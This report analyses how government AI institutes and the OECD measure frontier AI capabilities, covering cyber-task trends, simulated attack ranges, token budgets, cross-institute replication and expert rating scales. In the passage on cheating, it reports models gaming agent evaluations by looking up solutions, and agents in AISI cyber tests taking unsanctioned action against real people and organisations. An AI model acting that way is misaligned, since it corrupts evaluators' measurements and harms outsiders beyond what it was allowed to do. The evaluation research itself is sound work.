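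The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. This range doesn't account for errors that affect every model, such as wrong task times, so it is not a confidence interval. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. This gives the estimate some support, though both organisations use the same method and test many of the same models.

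In May 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded both" trends. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. Doubling every 4.7 months would have raised that to about 40 minutes by April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out, but AISI has since put the frontier at roughly 2 hours with the same token budget. This comparison exaggerates the jump if another model was already ahead of Sonnet 4.5 in September.

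AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. This is reasonable, because two models released within weeks of each other give almost no information about how fast capabilities will improve after them. A forecaster using the February trend would have been too cautious within three months, and one using the November trend would have done worse.

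### A simulated company network

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model attacks in many connected steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The range has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

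Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16 steps. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 runs. The table covers runs in which models could use up to 100 million tokens.

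| Model | Runs | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 0 |

One completion proves that a model can finish the range under these conditions. The success rate is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their 20 runs succeeded in total, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

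Other evidence makes a real improvement more likely. The newer version also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 runs. The first version never finished it. A forecasting question about "Mythos Preview" would have to specify the version, because AISI has published two results under the same name.

The zeros in the table are also uncertain. A model that finishes the range 45% of the time would still fail five runs in a row about 5% of the time. Two older models, Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, had at most 10 million tokens per run. No model has finished the range with fewer than 30 million, so these two had little chance of finishing it.

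A forecast of the first completion by any model avoids estimating a success rate, but its outcome depends on how many attempts AISI runs. A model with a 10% success rate has a 41% chance of at least one completion in five runs and a 65% chance in ten. AISI could therefore record a first completion earlier just by running more attempts. The average number of steps completed is less sensitive to the number of attempts and shows progress before any model finishes, although the steps may differ greatly in difficulty.

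### Token budgets

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates the doubling time, so that new results are comparable with old ones. At 50 million tokens, it found a 60% steeper trend for the past year's models. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months and raise yearly growth from 5.9 times to 17 times. Both rates could accurately describe the same models at different token limits.

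The low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens needed to solve a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs to solve it. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

Even 50 million tokens may be too few. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested ten models on 71 of AISI's cyber tasks and found that all ten were still improving at that limit. It counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is a lenient test. Outside cyber, going beyond the usual token budget added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, but only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming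 benchmark.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, recommend comparing generations of models at equal budgets, across a wide range of budgets. METR (2026), from outside government, takes a similar view. It considers a raw score adequate when extra spending hardly changes the result, but recommends a metric that accounts for spending when the returns are high. Returns are clearly high on cyber tasks.

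Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to larger token budgets on the narrow suite. AISI reported an average cost of about $10 per run at 50 million tokens, so five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Rerunning old models at the larger budget would be harder because developers may have withdrawn some of them.

AISI's published charts mix token budgets. In the April 2026 post on Mythos Preview, the apprentice-level results start with models from November 2022 and use 2.5 million tokens, while the expert-level results start in August 2025 and use 50 million. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level attempts, but that figure can't be compared with the expert-level results in the December report without knowing how much of the increase came from the larger budget. AISI also reduced the number of attempts per task from ten to five for newer models, which makes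 the scores slightly noisier but shouldn't bias them.

### Long tasks and human times

Only six tasks in the narrow suite take a person eight hours or more. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The estimated horizons of the best models can therefore depend strongly on which long tasks are included.

The best models also score at or near the maximum on these tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

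In May 2026 AISI said that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons. But that summer it published a frontier horizon of about 14 hours at 50 million tokens. The later calculation probably gave a finite answer because it used a penalised fit, which pulls extreme estimates towards moderate ones. The longest task in the suite is 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve and the strength of the penalty.

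If every estimate of how long a task takes a human expert were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error in the long tasks alone would distort the trend. Suppose the measured horizon of frontier models rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, which is one doubling every four months. If the tasks estimated at eight hours really take an expert four, the horizon doubled only twice, or once every six months.

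AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, and its estimated times for them may also be too long. AISI's rule of thumb is that an AI agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, yet Mythos Preview finished every task of eight hours or more with at most 2.5 million. However, newer models may need fewer tokens, and individual tasks vary widely around the rule. Timing more experts on the six tasks would help settle whether the estimates are too long, and would take only a few weeks of expert work.

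### Harder and more secure tests

AISI is building tougher tests to replace those that the best models now pass. It expects ranges without defences will soon stop showing which of the strongest models is better. McFadyen and colleagues found signs of this on "The Last Ones", where the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a high average number of steps and stopped improving before 100 million tokens. AISI plans ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

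*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, also argues that assessments now need active defenders. It warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. That dependence would make results harder to compare from year to year. If AISI hired a stronger defensive team in 2027 than in 2026, an equally capable model would complete fewer steps.

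Cheating creates a similar problem. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If AISI closes the loopholes or stops counting such runs as successes, scores will fall even though the models have not become weaker. To keep the series comparable, AISI would need to apply the new rule to its old records.

In summer 2026, AI agents in AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and by October AISI had tightened the security of its test environment. Until then, AISI had given models open internet access in these tests because a human attacker would have it. If the new environment restricts that access, models may no longer be able to download software and documentation they used before. Their scores could then drop, and a reader of the chart might mistake the drop for a slowdown in AI progress.

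AISI could measure the effect with a bridge study like NAEP's, testing the same models in both environments. It has used this design before, testing seven models on both an old and a new cyber range in 122 total runs, an average of about nine per model on each range. If half the runs were on each range, the 95% margin on the difference in overall completion rates could be as large as 18 percentage points, so a bridge study of that size would miss a moderate shift.

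A bridge study between the old and new environments is also difficult because AISI may no longer be willing to run models in the old one. If developers still offer the exact versions that AISI tested before the change, it could instead rerun those in the new environment and compare the results with its records.

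## Joint tests by several governments' institutes

CAISI and AISI use different tasks and scales, so comparing their results can't show whether two public bodies would get the same score for the same model. The international network of government AI institutes has run three joint exercises that provide evidence on this. In the first, three institutes gave one model the same mathematics questions, and their scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. Most of the gap disappeared once they had debugged their software. On a reading test, for which the institutes had deliberately written different prompts, their scores differed by more than 9 points.

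### One model, three institutes

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They accepted public benchmarks that were probably saturated because they wanted to compare methods, not learn anything new about the model. All three ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The F1 score gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one.

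| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, every institute put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason before answering. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, yet their first scores were the furthest apart. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different ways of extracting the final answer from its text. After the correction, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about three-fifths of the errors it had first recorded came from the test setup.

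The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, a difference of about 21 of the benchmark's 1,319 test questions. The network calls the corrected results aligned, and for most purposes they are. But a forecast that this model would reach 95% would be correct by two institutes' figures but not by the third's.

The reading scores differ because the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British institute gave basic instructions and no examples. Singapore's added four examples, and the model scored 4.2 points higher. The American institute gave no examples but had the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The model then scored 9.4 points higher than in the British test. The American institute changed the reasoning and the instructions together, so their separate effects are unknown. The margins of error in the table are far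 smaller than these gaps because they cover only chance variation, not the testers' choices.

### Graders in ten languages

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested safeguards rather than capabilities. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated over 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. An AI grader then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes judged the same answers.

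The human and AI graders disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, they disagreed because a model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning. These disagreements are large compared with the gaps between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, since every language came within roughly 10–15% of the English result. Changing the grader could create or hide a gap of that size, unless disagreements in opposite directions cancelled out.

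Human judgement also depends on where the graders are. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer for anything illegal there.

Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems with otherwise identical settings. This came closest to one institute repeating another's test, but neither the executive summary nor the methodological findings give the size of any difference in results.

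The second exercise also included cyber tests of Mistral Large. AISI ran them after members had agreed on the prompts. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), agreeing beforehand made the review faster than in the pilot. Only AISI ran the tests, so there was no second score to compare with its own.

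### Agents and their settings

The network published a third exercise in July 2025, in which the same nine members tested AI agents. These agents use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands of work. In the first, Singapore tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages.

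Graders disagreed more about agents than they had about chat answers, although the models and tasks also differed. One AI grader differed from the human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification, the humans failed it for starting, but some AI graders passed it because it hadn't completed the task.

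In the cyber strand, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two unnamed open models on Cybench, a set of 40 hard hacking puzzles, and InterCode, a set of 79 easier ones. All three started with the same baseline settings of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens and a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). Each institute then varied different settings. Seah and colleagues analyse the results by setting rather than by institute, so readers can't check whether the three institutes' baseline scores matched.

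Neither rewording the prompt nor removing one tool had a significant effect. Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39% from the lowest temperature to the highest, while Model F's barely changed. (The exercise's list of key findings reverses the two models, apparently by mistake.) Model F also ran with two other settings that limited its randomness, so the models' setups differed even at the same temperature.

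Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. But newer models gain much more from extra tokens on AISI's cyber tasks, so a common limit based on this exercise would soon have been too low.

The exercise also revealed faults in the tests. One InterCode task required the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". The error caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway. Still, two institutes that run the same faulty task can get matching scores that are both too low.

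No fourth exercise appears to have followed. The institutes have published their separate scores side by side only for the pilot, which used a single open model on easy question-and-answer tests. Those scores are little guide to how closely two institutes would agree on a closed frontier model working as an agent, because such tests have many more settings to get wrong.

### What the members agreed and what they left open

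In December 2025 the network met in San Diego and took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sign of a closer focus on measurement. The network's members, including the United States, stayed the same, and Britain became coordinator.

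In February 2026, the network published eight areas of consensus in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that testers should decide what they are measuring before they begin, match the setup to that purpose, and check transcripts for faults. They also agreed that testers should describe each evaluation separately, include uncertainty estimates, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Testers should also make the main findings clear to non-specialists and consider different languages and cultures.

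Five questions remained open:

- whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when money and time are short
- which details to share and which to withhold
- how flexible a reporting template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, rather than just the model inside it

Members agree that other testers should be able to reproduce a result, but they have not settled how much of a dangerous test to disclose. The agreed practices also leave the choice of prompt, scaffold and token budget to the tester. The American and British institutes could have followed all eight practices in the pilot and still reported reading scores of 83 and 73.

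NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the agreement a "preliminary consensus" and adds that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

By July 2026, when members met in Seoul, individual institutes had published answers to three of the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details that would help attackers or contaminate a test. France's institute recommended starting with light tests and going deeper only if the results could change a decision. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. The network has not adopted these views as common rules.

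The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first written guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at the same time. In it, the network tells testers to check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample, which addresses the main problem of the second exercise. It also asks them to record every change they make while refining a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the score. The guide does not cover agents, but the network plans to give them particular attention next.

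### NIST's protocols and the two meanings of accuracy

The network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, which is voluntary to adopt. In July, the guide still cited the January draft of that guidance. The network drew three principles for test design from the guidance: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. The first two can conflict, as they do in NIST's tailored assessments.

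A protocol like this helps a second institute copy the first one's test, but two institutes that design their tests separately may still choose different settings.

NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics, including the difference between benchmark accuracy (on the test's own questions) and generalized accuracy (on the wider class of questions they represent). Suppose a test has n questions and a model makes k attempts at each. Let W be the model's average variance between attempts at the same question, and let B be the variance in its true success rate across questions.

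standard error for benchmark accuracy = √(W ÷ (n × k))

standard error for generalized accuracy = √(B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k))

The extra term, B ÷ n, accounts for the possibility that another set of questions would have been easier or harder. In an invented example, a model has a 90% chance of success on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Its expected score is 50%, W is 0.09 and B is 0.16. The table gives 95% margins in percentage points.

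| Test | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 10 attempts each | ±1.9 | ±8.1 |
| 100 questions, 100 attempts each | ±0.6 | ±7.9 |
| 400 questions, 10 attempts each | ±0.9 | ±4.0 |

Extra attempts make the first margin very small but hardly change the second, which shrinks only with more questions.

The right margin of error for comparing two institutes' scores depends on whether they used the same questions. If both run the first test in the table on the same 100 questions, chance should rarely put their scores more than 2.6 points apart. A 5-point gap would mean their setups differ, even though each institute could correctly report a margin of 8 points for generalized accuracy. If each had written its own 100 questions of the same kind, chance could produce a gap of 11 points.

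The pilot's margins on GSM8K match the standard errors for generalized accuracy. But the institutes all used the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain the remaining 1.6-point gap between the British and American scores. Some difference in setup probably remained after the debugging.

NIST estimates these quantities with generalized linear mixed models, which resemble item response theory but can treat the questions as random draws from a larger pool. It applied this method to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. The method also estimates each question's difficulty. The trade publication ExecutiveGov notes that the gain in precision depends on specifying the statistical model correctly. Another difficulty is that benchmark writers rarely draw questions at random from a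 defined pool. If they favour questions that are easy to grade, the wider margin still won't cover the difference between the test and the work it is meant to represent.

### Runs in which the model cheats

CAISI and AISI have both found that models sometimes cheat in agent evaluations, for example by looking up a solution online. The scoring software counts these runs as successes. If testers treat such runs differently from one another, they will report different capabilities for the same model.

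Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and the software passes 60, but a reviewer finds that the agent cheated in 15 of those. An institute that uses the software's results reports 60%. One that counts the 15 as failures reports 45%. One that excludes them reports 45 successes in 85 attempts, or 53%. Excluding them assumes that the agent would have solved those tasks honestly about as often as it solved the others, which is doubtful if agents tend to cheat when they are stuck.

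The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, if the institute can still get the same model. Until then, it can publish the score under each rule. Both steps depend on finding the cheating. Seah and colleagues warn that automated reviews of transcripts miss some problems and report others that aren't there, so two institutes with the same rule could still disagree about how many runs it covers.

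## The OECD's scales of AI against human abilities

In June 2025 the OECD published nine AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with human abilities such as language and vision on scales from 1 to 5. Experts assign the levels based on benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, and use their own judgement where such evidence is missing. Unlike the institutes, the OECD doesn't run its own tests to set the levels. It released the indicators as a beta version, with one set of ratings describing AI as of November 2024.

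### Nine abilities, five levels

Thirty-two experts, mostly from computer science and psychology, wrote the detailed chapters behind the scales, and another 25 reviewed them. Level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago. At level 5, AI can do everything people can do with that ability. Each rating describes the best AI of any kind, so different technologies lead on different scales. The table gives the ratings from the OECD's overview.

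| Ability | Level | Systems behind the rating | What the next level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o | Interpreting context well and learning continuously |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program | Adapting work to a changing context |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models | Learning step by step from the world |
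| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and Sony's robot AIBO | Inferring people's intentions |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs that follow logical rules | Solving problems described in everyday language |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models | Evaluating its own knowledge |
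| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Handling varied objects amid moderate clutter |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and factory automation | Doing multi-step tasks and working with people |

The language scale combines the meaning a system can handle, the forms it works in (such as text or speech), the number of languages, and how well it draws on knowledge, reasons and learns. At level 1, a system matches keywords in one language and follows rules that people wrote, as in a simple web search. A level 2 system produces grammatical sentences, draws on a single body of text and works in two forms, but only in languages with plenty of data. The OECD puts Apple's assistant Siri at the low end of this level.

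At level 3, a system reliably gets the meaning right, draws on many bodies of text and shows some logical and social reasoning. Developers can improve it with further training without rebuilding it. At level 4, a system interprets context appropriately, has knowledge on the scale of the web, covers languages with little written material and keeps learning. At level 5, a system also handles tone and humour, thinks critically about events as they happen and can learn any language from a small sample.

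GPT-4o only just reached level 3. The experts thought it reasoned poorly, invented facts and couldn't learn as it went along, but gave it a 3 because it had most of the level's other features. The OECD's overview says a system needs "most aspects" of a level to earn it, but the chapter on method says that AI rated at a level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that point. A rater who applied the stricter rule would have given GPT-4o a 2. Another might have given it a 4, because the typical task at level 4 is dialogue, which is what ChatGPT was built for. A forecaster therefore can't predict the rating from the descriptions alone.

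Rating the best system of any kind can also hide progress in language models. The published rating for creativity is 3 because of AlphaZero, a 2017 system, while the overview rates typical language models at 2. The rating for problem solving is 2 because of older rule-based programs, while *From PISA to AI*, a post by the OECD project team, rates language models at 1. Language models could rise a whole level on either scale without changing the published rating.

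### Why the OECD chose expert ratings

The project team's main objection to benchmark scores is that almost nobody can interpret them. In its post, the team gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.893 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and asks whether that means AI is ready for use throughout the economy. An average of many benchmarks would be no easier to interpret, and it would have large gaps. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* points out that researchers write benchmarks for the problems they are working on and tend to leave out tasks that are far too easy or too hard for current systems. Social interaction and creativity have few formal tests, so an average would give them little weight or none.

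The OECD also argues that human abilities change slowly, so a scale based on them can stay the same while AI surpasses one benchmark after another.

Experts still had to rely on the evidence available in each field. For vision, the scale's three authors examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600. About half performed at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. The authors also rated 32 component skills using published research, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. For manipulation, the OECD lists 11 benchmark tasks but no benchmark that fully covers level 4 or 5.

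In *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, Staneva writes that the OECD wanted measures that policymakers could use as they use GDP growth, inflation or the unemployment rate. It planned five to ten measures that would summarise a complicated subject for non-experts, and it planned to repeat them regularly. The nine scales meet the first aim, because there are few of them and non-experts can understand a sentence such as "robots can set a table for a meal".

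The OECD's ratings differ from a statistic such as inflation, which statisticians calculate from recorded prices by a written procedure. A rise in inflation from 2% to 3% is the same size as a rise from 3% to 4%. The OECD's levels are in order, but nothing establishes that they are evenly spaced, so an average of the nine ratings or a yearly growth rate would mean little.

The OECD has nevertheless used the levels in calculations. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, compares AI's abilities with those each occupation requires and turns the differences into a gap index. Office and administrative support jobs have the smallest total gap, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. A total across nine scales depends on how much each step between levels counts, so spacing the levels differently could change how occupations rank.

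### Durable levels that rarely move

Levels defined in words can outlast any benchmark. For example, no developer can reach the top of the object manipulation scale by training on leaked questions, because level 5 includes helping a person to get dressed.

The OECD suggests that reaching level 5 on every scale could mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. An official definition would help forecasters, but this one would be hard to apply. An AI that did all office work perfectly would not qualify without a capable robot body. Level 5 in creativity also requires "intentionality, authenticity and full agency", and it is unclear what evidence would convince a sceptical panel that a system had these qualities.

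Because each level covers so much, the ratings would seldom change. From its 2024 ratings, AI would have to rise a total of 23 levels to reach level 5 on all nine scales. If it did so in ten years and the ratings were updated every year, at least 67 of the 90 ratings published would repeat the previous year's. A forecaster who always predicted "no change" would be right about three-quarters of the time, even though AI had caught up with people on every scale. Separate ratings for the parts of each scale, such as the six parts of language, would change more often. Staneva expected the components to be available to users who wanted more detail.

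The way the experts built the scales also affects where today's ratings fall. All nine are 2 or 3, which the OECD acknowledges is an indirect result of putting what AI had already achieved in the lower levels and what remained in the upper ones. Experts who built new scales in 2030 might well put that year's AI near the middle again. The project team concludes that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales", but the evidence for this is the list of things AI couldn't do in 2024, rather than the ratings.

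### How much depends on the raters

The problem-solving scale shows how much a rating can depend on the experts who assign it. Level 3 includes word problems like those in standardised school tests. In the institutes' joint pilot in late 2024, Llama 3.1 405B solved about 95% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. But in November 2024, the OECD's experts finalised ratings that put language models at about level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle, because they considered the models too brittle.

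Both findings are defensible. GSM8K is public, so language models may have trained on some of its questions, and level 3 also includes reasoning about other people's intentions. But a panel that trusted benchmarks more could reasonably have rated language models higher.

Some panels were very small. One person wrote the manipulation chapter and another wrote the chapter on knowledge, learning and memory, although outside reviewers checked the scales. The overview table gives a single level for each ability, with no range or vote. It puts metacognition at level 2, while the OECD's detailed chapter puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3". A bet on whether AI had reached level 3 on metacognition by 2024 could therefore end in a dispute, because the report could support either answer.

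The scales themselves may change too. Two of them deal at different levels with language models' tendency to invent facts. The knowledge scale requires a fix at level 5, while the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the two in future versions. If it does, a rating could rise or fall although no AI system had changed, much as NAEP's reading scores moved in 1986 when the booklets changed.

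The OECD could detect both problems by asking each new panel to rate an old system, such as GPT-4o, alongside the new ones. If the old system's rating changed, the cause would have to be the raters, the scale or new evidence about that system. This would be an inexpensive version of the bridge studies that school examiners run.

### The update planned for early 2026

The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. The project team had left reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for that edition. The OECD also planned to start monthly expert surveys in 2026 and to begin developing new tests in 2027, with the long-term aim of "a PISA for AI".

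The update does not appear to have come out on time. In June 2026 the page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project listed no new ratings among its publications. In July the OECD still described the indicators as a beta version and promised the first full version after more feedback and work on a procedure for updates. A forecast of the language rating for early 2026 would have had no outcome to score it against.

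Meanwhile the OECD has built a database of what the indicators imply for different occupations, which it introduced at an April 2026 conference session, *AI’s Implications for work* (2026). If the database and the exposure measure use the November 2024 ratings, the "current" AI they describe was well over a year old when they appeared.

### Experts predict how AI would do on an adult skills test

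The indicators grew out of an older and more precise exercise, in which computer scientists judged whether AI could answer each question in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. The test, usually called PIAAC, measures literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers among people aged 16 to 65. Nobody ran an AI system on the test; AI got credit for a question if most of the experts thought it could answer it.

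This method has advantages over rating a broad ability such as "language", because every expert judges the same concrete task and the OECD already knows how adults perform on it. But people who write tests for humans take some skills for granted. For example, an AI system may fail a question meant to test counting because it can't recognise the objects in the picture. A system may also do well on a test but fail at slightly different tasks.

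Eleven computer scientists took part in the first round, in 2016. They rated AI's performance as about equal to that of adults at Level 2 on PIAAC's scale. That scale runs from below Level 1 to Level 5 and is unrelated to the levels of the AI indicators. The second round began in December 2021 with 11 experts. In September 2022, four specialists in mathematical reasoning also rated the numeracy questions, bringing the numeracy panel to 15. The table gives the main results from the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023).

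| Second round | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions AI could answer | About 80% | About two-thirds |
| Change since 2016 | Up 25 percentage points | Probably little |
| Adults with similar results | Level 3 | Level 2 on easier questions, Level 3 on harder ones |
| Adults at or below that level | 90% | 57% (Level 2) or 88% (Level 3) |
| Projection for 2026 | The entire test | The entire test |

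The report's abstract overstates the results when it says that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy. The 90% includes everyone at Level 3, and the experts rated AI as close to those adults, not ahead of them.

The experts broadly agreed on the literacy result, and the rise since 2016 fits the arrival of language models such as GPT. However, the two rounds aren't perfectly comparable because, as the OECD notes, they used different rating scales. In the second round, the experts rated each question from 0% (confident that AI could not solve it) to 100% (confident that it could).

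The numeracy result is much weaker. Five experts thought AI would fail most of the questions, and another five thought it could answer most of them. The majority on each question averaged only 62% of the experts, and the OECD warns that the results may be arbitrary because a single vote often decided a question. If 11 people tossed coins instead, the average majority would also be 62%, and with 15 people it would be about 60%. The experts weren't guessing, but with two consistent camps of equal size, the few experts in between decided the outcome, so a slightly different panel could have reported a very different score.

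The camps disagreed mainly about what they were rating. Some experts imagined a separate program for each type of question, such as one for reading tables and another for interpreting graphs. Others imagined one system that could handle every type of question, and rated it lower. The OECD consulted experts on clearer instructions in March 2022, and the four specialists used the revised instructions that September.

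The project also tried the method on work tasks. In July 2022, twelve experts rated AI on 13 tasks from occupational exams, such as moving a paralysed patient or designing a lid for a container. These tasks were harder to rate because they combine many abilities and were often unfamiliar to computer scientists. Staneva describes a second attempt, in which the experts rated AI separately on each ability a task required. The later indicators also describe separate abilities instead of whole jobs.

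At least five of the 15 experts in the second PIAAC round later helped write the indicators, including two of the three people who wrote the language scale. Agreement between the two exercises would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

### The projections for 2026 fall due

Both rounds produced projections for 2026. Only three of the computer scientists made them in the first round, according to the OECD's *Assessment of computer capabilities to answer questions*. In the second round, the OECD asked all the experts how AI would develop over the next five years, and they expected it to be able to solve both tests in full by 2026.

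Nobody appears to have scored these projections publicly. As of June 2026, the project's publication list included no repeat of the PIAAC exercise. It included a 2023 paper comparing GPT with 15-year-olds on PISA, the OECD's school test, and the project team wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT could outperform most students on tests of that kind. This is some evidence for the projections, but PISA has different questions and test-takers from PIAAC.

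Results on harder mathematics suggest that calculation is no longer the obstacle. In CAISI's July 2026 report, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on OTIS-AIME, a set of competition problems far harder than everyday numeracy tasks. PIAAC's numeracy questions also involve images, tables and graphs, and the evidence on those is more mixed. The one model in NIST's first AITE results did badly on images of quantum dots and DNA data, though these are much more specialised than a chart in an adult skills test.

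The experts were probably right, or nearly right, about what the best models can do by now. Whether they were strictly right depends on what "the entire test" means. If it means every question, a model with a 99% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly would have only a 60% chance of passing. A forecast of "at least 95%" would almost certainly be correct for the same model.

The parties would also have to agree on the kind of evidence. The original figures were experts' opinions, so the closest match would be a new panel rating the same questions. Running models on the test would be more direct, but the results could differ from the experts' ratings for reasons other than progress since 2021, such as the experts having been too optimistic. The parties would also have to settle the dispute over whether to assess one general system or many narrow ones, since a different model might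 do best on each type of question.

There is now little reason to ask experts how AI would do on a written test like PIAAC instead of running models on it. The OECD owns the PIAAC questions and could run open-weight models on them. If it stored copies of the models released by the end of 2026, it could still test them in later years. Expert judgement remains useful for abilities that nobody can yet test properly, such as managing a rowdy classroom.

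## Who may test and who may publish in the United States and the European Union

The OECD can rate AI without asking developers for access, because its experts mostly work from published evidence. A public body that wants to test an unreleased model needs access from the developer, and it needs its government's permission to publish the results. In the United States, developers give access voluntarily, and in 2026 the White House reportedly took more control over what CAISI could publish. In the European Union, the Commission can legally demand access but has no duty to publish what it finds.

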